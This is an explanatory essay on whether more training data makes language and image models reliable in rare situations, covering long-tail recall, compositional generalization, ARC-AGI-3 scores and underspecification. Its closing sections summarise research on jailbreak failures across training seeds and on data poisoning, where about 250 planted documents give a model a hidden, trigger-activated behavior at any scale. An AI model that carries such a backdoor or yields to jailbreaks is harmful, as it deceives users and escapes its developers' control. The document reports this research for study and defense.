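In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied real models rather than the idealized ones in the proofs, and measured how accuracy on a question varies with the number of training documents relevant to it. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested models on two standard collections of factual questions. The largest version of BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

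That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If a larger training set multiplied every question's document count by the same factor and this trend held, doubling the data would add about 3 points, and raising accuracy from 25 to 95 percent would take about ten million times as much text. These figures are rough because they come from comparing different questions within one model, not from following the same questions as the data grows, and because the trend must flatten before accuracy reaches 100 percent.

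The document counts were also usually higher than the number of documents that taught the model a fact. When the researchers read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some of it.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using the answers of human annotators who could read the relevant passage. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, the reverse of the pattern in models.

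Kandpal and colleagues got more direct evidence by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice on C4, a large collection of web text. After the first run, they grouped questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained and chose 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had mostly failed those already. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell so much more on questions with many relevant documents.

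Collecting text from new sources may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by document count in each of five data sets, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that was scarce in one data set was usually scarce in the others, even though different groups had assembled them. This suggests that another general web collection would mostly add documents about facts already well covered.

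### The same pattern in images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar relationship in models that connect images with text. They studied 34 models and counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of animals and everyday objects, appeared in five training sets. Each time the number of examples of a concept grew by the same factor, performance on it rose by roughly the same amount, so steady gains required exponentially more examples. More than two thirds of the concepts each made up a negligible share of the training data.

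The relationship might have arisen because common concepts also have more training images that resemble the test images. To check, the researchers took a set of 200 million training samples and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. Accuracy dropped considerably, but frequency still predicted which concepts a model would handle well. The pattern also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

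They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and a bird called the tropical kingbird. Models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a widely used image test, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Recognizing a kingbird in a photograph is different from recalling a fact, so the study is relevant to language models mainly because it shows that slow learning of rare items also happens with images.

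### When the count stays the same

A larger training set may contain more examples of a rare item, and it certainly contains more text about everything else. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) separated these two changes for rare words by comparing models trained on 10 million and 100 million words.

Their test checks whether a model gives higher probabilities to sentences that use a word correctly than to sentences that misuse it. For example, the researchers swap "cat" and "boat" in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" to make incorrect versions. Other parts of the test check grammar, such as whether the model gives "sleep" a higher probability than "sleeping" after "couldn't". The tested words appear in the training text anywhere from once to more than 512 times, and the grammar tests include some word forms that never appear.

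On average, models trained on 10 million words scored 20.8 percentage points lower on the rarest words than on the most common ones. For models trained on 100 million words, the drop was 16.3 points. The larger training set also improved average scores for rare words that appeared the same number of times, such as words that appeared only twice in each set. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the additional text helped the models make better use of the context around each word.

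This is good evidence that more data can help with rare items indirectly, but the improvement was uneven. The drop shrank from 12.6 to 7.9 points on grammatical agreement, but only from 31.9 to 29.1 points on word meanings. Agreement follows general rules, whereas a word's meaning usually has to be learned from sentences that use it. All the models were also tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters, and Algayres and colleagues do not know whether the effect continues in larger models with more data.

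The choice of model also mattered more for rare words. Among the models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst scores on word meanings was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones. Two models with the same training data and similar scores on common words could therefore differ a great deal on rare ones.

### What became of the old forecasts

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for such questions, gave an estimate of more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure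 of a quadrillion (10^15).

The straight-line pattern has largely held. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that factual recall still rose in proportion to the logarithm of size. Size accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in recall among these models, and 71 percent across a wider group of 28 that included models using only some of their parameters for each token.

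But the position of the line depended on how developers had trained the models. The Llama models consistently did better than expected for their size, while the Gemma and Qwen models did worse. A forecast based on BLOOM therefore applies only to models trained like BLOOM. Even a quadrillion parameters would be about 2,500 times as many as the largest of the 16 models had. Current models do well on difficult factual questions and, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, are far smaller than that.

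Recent scores come from a test of specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the company Artificial Analysis. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the main score added a point for each correct answer, subtracted one for each wrong answer and gave zero for declining. The highest accuracy on an early leaderboard was 56 percent, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On a later leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67 percent.

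Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still answered 79 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Nobody has published how many training documents contain each answer, so these results can't be placed on Kandpal and colleagues' original curve, but they make the old forecast look far too pessimistic about later models. How much of the progress came from more data is unclear, since the models also differ in size, design and later training.

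### Facts that a model has learned but can't recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at one of these tasks.

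The test for recalling the fact was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the passage, again getting each right more than half the time. Two of the questions asked about the fact in reverse. For example, if the fact was that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question would ask which band played its first concert there.

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. The researchers used page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is, and compared the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

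| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the figures shows that the model could directly recall about 60 percent of all the facts from the least-viewed pages. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the share rose to about 79 percent. The extra steps helped especially with rare facts, even though no question required combining several facts.

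Kandpal and colleagues interpreted low accuracy on rare facts as a failure to learn them, which was probably often true of the smaller models of that time. Among the Gemma 3 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. For the strongest recent models, however, most failures on this test were failures to recall facts the model had already stored. When a model already stores nearly all of the facts, more text stating them can do little to improve storage, although it might make them easier to recall.

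Later stages of a model's development can make recall worse. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research in which models lost isolated facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Badhe and colleagues point to how models choose tokens when generating text. Common settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, and these may include the correct name in a rare fact.

The facts Calderon and colleagues tested were not especially rare for a large training set. Even a little-viewed Wikipedia page probably appears in most training sets, and other sites often copy it. The study therefore does not estimate how many facts a model stores from a single obituary or a local newspaper. It also measured whether the model was right more than half the time, which is a very low standard for reliability in medicine or law.

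### Looking facts up and declining to answer

Retrieval means searching for relevant text and adding it to the prompt, so that the model can read a fact instead of having to remember it. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with the GPT-Neo family of models, which have up to 20 billion parameters. When they gave the models the passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, especially for rare facts. The models then did better on facts with few relevant training documents than on facts with many, as people had.

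In practice, a system has to find the passage itself. Kandpal and colleagues used a standard search method to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. This also raised accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all for rare facts, although the search was somewhat less likely to find the answer for those facts. The whole system's failure rate therefore depends on how often no source states the fact, the search misses it, or the model misreads it.

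Retrieval can reduce accuracy when a model doesn't need it. Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence. This raised accuracy on the meanings of the rarest words by about 5 percentage points on average, but usually lowered accuracy on more common words and on grammar. Their models were very small, and current models are probably much better at ignoring unhelpful text.

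If the search finds nothing, the model must still either answer or decline. On the current test from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12 percent wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9 percent. When it did not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

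Google's Gemini 4 models did much better by that measure. When two of them failed to give the correct answer, they gave a wrong one only 4 percent of the time. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, was 8 percent. A model can achieve a low rate without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong.

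## When learning carries over to situations never seen

A model that has learned to multiply can give the price of 37 bolts at $4.15 each, even if no training document contains that sum. It can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because no rule determines the date. Many unusual situations are more like the bolt calculation, in that the details are new but the principles behind the right answer are not. Text about common situations may therefore teach principles that also cover rare ones, which is the best reason to expect more data to make models reliable in rare situations. This argument became much stronger during 2026, when models learned to solve puzzles that people had designed to be unlike anything in the training data.

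### How a rule replaces examples

Suppose that questions about doses involve 1,000 drugs, 50 levels of kidney function and 100 body weights. These 1,150 parts make five million combinations. A model that learned every combination separately would need millions of examples. A model that knew each drug's standard dose, and how kidney function and weight change a dose, could answer questions about combinations it had never seen. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization. Adding 20 age groups would raise the number of combinations to 100 million but give the model only 20 more parts to learn. Once it had learned them, it could answer questions about the new combinations too, even though nearly all of them would be missing from any training set.

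More text can help here even if it contains none of the missing combinations. When a drug appears in text about many kinds of patient, a model can more easily separate the drug's effect from the patient's. A rule also takes up far less of a model's limited capacity than millions of separate answers would, so training somewhat favors the rule. Misra and Mahowald's small models learned a rare grammatical construction partly from related phrases. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement of a more striking case from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots.

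Learning about the parts of a situation may not carry over when the combination has effects that none of the parts has alone. Two drugs can be safe separately and dangerous together, and a model may have learned everything about each drug without learning about the interaction. If it applies the general rule to the pair, it will give a confident wrong answer. Exceptions that come up often tend to be well documented, so the undocumented ones are mostly rare. A model could therefore be right about nearly all of the combinations missing from its training data and still be wrong about the few where a mistake does the most damage.

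### Volume and variety

Early experiments on composition were discouraging. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) taught neural networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. For some networks, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with many longer commands that used other verbs. These networks failed almost every time on commands such as "jump twice".

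More recent work suggests that the variety of the training data matters more than its volume. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether image models trained on, for example, red squares and blue circles could recognize a blue square. Accuracy fell by between 27 and 95 percent on combinations missing from the training data, and adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough to fix this. With the number of images held fixed, models handled new combinations better when the training data included more classes. They also improved when the number of classes stayed the same but more of the possible combinations appeared in training.

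Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found a similar effect in language. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, had seemed better at handling familiar words in new positions than new sentence structures. An example of the first is interpreting "hamster" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as the subject. An example of the second is interpreting "The vase on the shelf broke" after seeing phrases like "on the shelf" attached only to grammatical objects.

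Moisio and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the data sets, which contained many different words but few different structures. They varied both kinds of diversity in published data sets and found that diversity was as closely related to success with structures as to success with words. They measured structural diversity by counting the different ways to build a type of phrase, so a million sentences of the form "the cat saw the dog" add no structural variety, whichever animals they mention. The finding conflicts with an earlier explanation that the difficulty comes from how much the combinations in the test differ from those in the training data.

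These experiments used narrow tasks in which the researchers knew every part and every combination. Nobody can list the parts of a trillion-token web collection, so it's hard to say how much variety a larger collection adds.

### Accuracy on the line

Another line of research asks whether improvement on familiar data carries over when conditions change. Researchers test many models on two data sets, one like the training data and one that differs from it, such as photographs from another source. They then plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for many image data sets the points lay close to a straight line, once they had rescaled the accuracies:

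Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which stretches out the differences between accuracies close to 100 percent. The constants a and b depend on the pair of data sets. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90 percent accuracy on familiar data gets about 78 percent on shifted data, and one with 99 percent gets about 97 percent. The better model makes far fewer mistakes on the shifted data, without any training for the new conditions. But its error rate more than triples from familiar to shifted data, while the weaker model's roughly doubles.

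This relationship supports the case for scaling, since anything that improves ordinary accuracy should also improve accuracy under the shift. But Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificially corrupted images and for images of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the relationship looks regular partly because of which tests researchers use. A model might recognize cows partly by the grass around them, which raises its accuracy on ordinary photographs and lowers it on photographs of cows on beaches. Many popular tests don't include shifts that make such a shortcut harmful. Rare situations may often involve such shifts, because the cues that usually accompany a problem can be absent or misleading.

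Some models lie well above the line that others form, meaning they lose less accuracy when conditions change. The best-known example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several possible causes of its robustness, including the size of the data set, the captions and the variety of the images. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause, and that the captions and the size of the data set contributed little or nothing.

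Combining more sources does not always make a model more robust, however. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six collections of images and text. No collection was best for every kind of shift, and mixing them sometimes produced a model less robust than one trained on the best single collection. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a source will help under the conditions a user will meet.

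Language models show a related pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data and the method of splitting text into tokens largely determined how a model's loss on one body of text related to its loss on other text and tasks. The model's size and design had little effect. Two developers could therefore reach the same loss on familiar text but get different results elsewhere because they had chosen different training data.

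### Tasks designed to be new

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well people and computer systems solve problems they have not met before. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. In each problem, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still performed poorly on the 2019 version in March 2026, after years of growth in training data. Scores rose once developers built models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

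The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, so the test includes composition.

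To check for novelty, the designers also asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The designers also had automated players press buttons at random for a million steps, to confirm that luck alone would not complete any level after the first. People could solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, so a model that wins only after long trial and error gets little credit.

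When the test came out, the most capable models scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives later scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, according to an ARC Prize results table. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and solved five that no model had solved.

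By September the result depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, the developer's software also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores for two later models:

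| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard setup, with 81.2 percent according to Faisal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. In eight months, models went from almost complete failure to mastering games that nobody had explained to them. Anyone who argues that language models can handle only what their training text describes now has to explain these results.

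### What produced the progress

The amount of training data can't explain the gap between the two setups, because both use the same trained model. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves added 37 points to its score and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier case of the effect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar functions enabled, completed all six levels of a game where no leading model had passed the first.

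More reasoning at answering time also raised scores on the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent with medium reasoning and 62.7 percent with the maximum. The extra reasoning also saved money, because the model finished games in fewer moves. In the adapted setup, extra reasoning made hardly any difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent there with its reasoning setting at "none".

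Tools can have an equally large effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan their moves by running it. This method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without changing the model's parameters. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and because anyone designing such software has access to the public games. Still, these advantages are unlikely to account for most of the 82-point gain.

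The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 that was based on an openly available model and ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tried short series of actions, then recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. In one submission, after six hours, the system loaded parameters from additional reinforcement learning. Its best score on the public leaderboard was 75.6 percent, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

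Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the first set of grid puzzles. That model is less than a thousandth the size of the one in Frieder's system. Moderate success on such puzzles evidently does not require an enormous general-purpose model, although all the highest scores come from much larger models.

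Training data may still explain part of the success. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct reasoning. New test puzzles are then no longer far from the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or design. It points to Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' numbering of colors although the prompt had not mentioned it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, similarly warns that the gains may come mostly from large amounts of artificial data. The developers have not published their training data, so outsiders can't check.

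The survey treats the drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of how much worse models do when puzzles combine more steps. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93 to 69 percent. The drop has since nearly vanished for the best models, with GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5 and 95.8 percent. But success on one kind of unfamiliar task does not guarantee success on the next. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the first version, 81.7 percent on the second and 2.6 percent on the third. The third version uses games that also require exploration and memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, but anyone who had relied on the model's puzzle scores would have badly overestimated its performance on the games.

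The volume of training data still matters. Every leading system starts with a model trained on an immense amount of text, and better software helps only if the model can reason well enough to use it. The ARC Prize Foundation also argues that reasoning models work best in subjects that their training data covers well and in which a computer can check the answers. However, the results don't include a comparison in which developers changed only the number of training tokens.

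### When the names and numbers change

A model that has learned a rule should apply it equally well whatever the details of the problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this with grade-school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied from version to version, and changing the numbers usually lowered it more than changing the names. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, and the accuracy of the worst-affected model fell by about 65 percent.

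Those models are now old, but related weaknesses appeared in stronger ones. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered difficult competition problems in two ways. Some changes left the original method of solution intact, while others looked just as small but made it useless. The second kind lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini by about 16 percentage points. The researchers found that models sometimes applied a familiar method without checking whether it still worked. More practice on standard problems might even worsen this failure of generalization, since it makes models more likely to use the standard method.

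Language models now fail much less often on school arithmetic, but the remaining failures can cluster around a single detail, like the fraction 2/7 in Kim and colleagues' tests. The model that had trouble with 2/7 usually calculated fractions of whole numbers correctly, so it had learned something very close to the rule. An evaluator who tried a few dozen other fractions would have had no reason to suspect a problem with 2/7.

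### What success on new tasks establishes

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules and act on them. This weakens the argument that a model must fail in any situation missing from its training data. But someone deciding whether to use a model in a particular rare situation can't get a failure rate from the score.

The games let a player learn more along the way than most rare situations do. A model can try a move, see what happens and change its approach, and some games let it undo a mistake. A doctor who asks about an unusual pair of drugs may act on the first answer and discover that it was wrong only after it harms the patient. Success at learning by experiment therefore indicates little about how often a model's first answer is right when nobody can experiment.

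A model with a perfect test score may still fail often enough to matter elsewhere. A model that fails independently on one new task in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 of them without a failure. That failure rate would apply only to tasks chosen in the same way. The model's failure rate for one pair of drugs could be far higher, particularly if the pair is an exception to a rule the model has learned well.

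Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive and welcomed its use of explicit models of each game. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust that ability is. Experience with its successor gives some reason to doubt its robustness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often struggled to understand what the user wanted. The model that earned a perfect score by inferring the unstated goals of unfamiliar games could still misunderstand ordinary requests.

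## Why more data of the usual kind can leave a rare failure in place

Training lowers a model's average loss, nearly all of which comes from common situations. Another trillion tokens of ordinary text therefore changes the model's behavior in a rare situation only as far as the model handles that situation like the common ones. If the model handles it differently, the extra text can leave a failure there unchanged.

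### What ordinary examples leave open

A formula much simpler than a language model shows the problem. Suppose that it predicts the right dose of a drug from a patient's weight, with a reduction for patients who lack a certain enzyme:

dose = a × weight − b × deficiency

Deficiency is 1 for patients who lack the enzyme and 0 for everyone else. If a developer fits the formula to a million patients who all have the enzyme, the records give a very precise value for a, but every value of b fits them equally well. A second million patients of the same kind would not narrow b down. Its final value depends on incidental details, such as where the fitting procedure started.

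Suppose the developer adds k patients who lack the enzyme. Once a is known, the uncertainty in b is about σ/√k, where σ is the typical random variation between patients. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the number of ordinary patients, so 25 patients with the deficiency determine b about equally well whether they are added to 10,000 other records or ten million.

A formula with no term for the deficiency would treat patients with and without it alike. Ordinary records would then determine the dose for deficient patients too, and that dose would be too high because they need less than other patients. A language model has billions of parameters instead of two, so it is hard to know in advance which situations it treats alike.

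Ordinary examples sometimes help with a rare category. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) studied systems that judge whether a text is positive, neutral or negative about a particular person or thing. In one data set, negative examples were extremely rare. Adding only neutral and positive examples could still improve the detection of negative ones, because the added examples covered more subjects and contexts.

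They can also do harm. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, studied models that predict how objects move in video. A short clip demonstrates the current physical rule, such as how strongly objects rebound when they collide, and the model has to apply it from a new starting position. Xiao and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on common rules may follow those even when the clip supports a rare one. Their own method makes this preference explicit. It chooses a rare rule only if that rule explains the clip better than the common rule by more than

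τ × ln(n_common / n_rare)

where each n counts training examples and τ sets the strength of the preference. If the common rule goes from being as frequent as the rare one to being 16 times as frequent, the required advantage rises from zero to about 2.8τ, although the model has seen just as many rare examples as before. Setting τ to zero removes the preference. Language models have no such setting, and the study did not test them, but they too learn from very uneven data.

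### When common tasks overwrite rare ones

A model can be trained on a rare situation and still not retain what it learned. It learns from one batch of text at a time, and later batches can undo what it learned from earlier ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models forget rare tasks in this way.

They first proved, for simple models trained on a mixture of 32 tasks, that a model with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much it reduces the error on that task. A feature that is essential to one example in 10,000 therefore ranks below one that reduces error a thousandth as much but applies to every example. More data from the same mixture doesn't change the ranking, and training for up to ten times as long did not lower the loss.

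Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, adding examples of two invented tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. With the same total number of examples, loss on a task was higher when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch. Larger models forgot less between examples, which let them build on what they had already learned.

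Developers usually enlarge their models along with their training sets, so part of this problem should shrink as both grow. But the experiments did not include extremely rare tasks or models as large as current ones. They also don't show how large a model must be to retain something that appears once in a billion documents.

### Equal on the usual test, different elsewhere

If ordinary data don't determine all of a model's behavior, two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Those models may behave very differently in other conditions. A simple mismatch between the training data and real use, by contrast, would tend to give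 every model the same defect.

One of their experiments used five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts missing words. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. From each copy, the researchers trained 20 models, each with a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the usual test.

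The researchers then gave the models stress tests designed to expose particular weaknesses, such as relying on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both contain the same words. On most of the stress tests, scores varied far more than on the usual test. Across 12 stress tests, the correlation with the usual score ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, so the model with the best usual score would generally not have been the most robust. Results on different stress tests were also mostly weakly related, so passing one was little evidence of passing another.

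BERT is small and old, but newer models show the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a language model that transcribes speech six times, with different random seeds, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. On similar recordings held back from training, the six models' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on audiobooks did worst.

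More data did not reliably reduce the differences. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequal the error rates were for speakers of different ethnic groups. When the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings, this measure varied 37 percent more between seeds. Expanding to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not eliminate it. The researchers couldn't establish how much of the reduction came from variety and how much from volume.

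Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, carried out a larger comparison of text models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different data sets with three seeds each. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, which produced 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks:

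| What differed between two models | Average correlation between their failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Only the seed of the later safety training | 0.984 |
| The seed of the original training run | 0.811 |
| The original training run and its data | 0.779 |

The particular training run therefore affected which prompts a model failed on much more than the choice of data did. Even repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced a model whose weaknesses matched the original's only slightly better than those of a model trained with a new seed.

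A correlation of 0.811 is still high, however. On the prompts that one model failed most often, another model trained on the same data failed only about 7 percent less often. The data also accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed overall. All 75 original runs used 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger training set would make models fail in more similar ways.

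Other evidence suggests that larger models do become more alike, though less so on rare material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that late in training, the predictions of larger models converged faster, while those of smaller models did not converge. Predictions also converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for infrequent ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training, apart from some outliers, but models that are consistent overall can still disagree about rare inputs.

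### A fixed number of documents

The clearest experiment on data volume comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set to give a model a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The phrase stands in for a rare situation, and researchers can make it as common or uncommon as they like.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents had a similar effect at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest models, and 0.0035 percent for the smallest models trained on the standard amount of text for their size. The largest models were trained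 on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not dilute the effect.

Model size might have hidden the effect of dilution, since larger models can learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the planted documents still worked about equally well. When they planted examples in the later stage of training instead, increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The effect depended on the absolute number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The clean text, like the patients with normal enzymes in the dose formula, contained no information about the rare case.

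Average performance depends on bad data differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the training text and found that the damage to models' ability to predict clean text followed a power law in the corrupted share. Adding clean text reduces that share, so it should repair average performance even if it leaves a narrow planted behavior in place.

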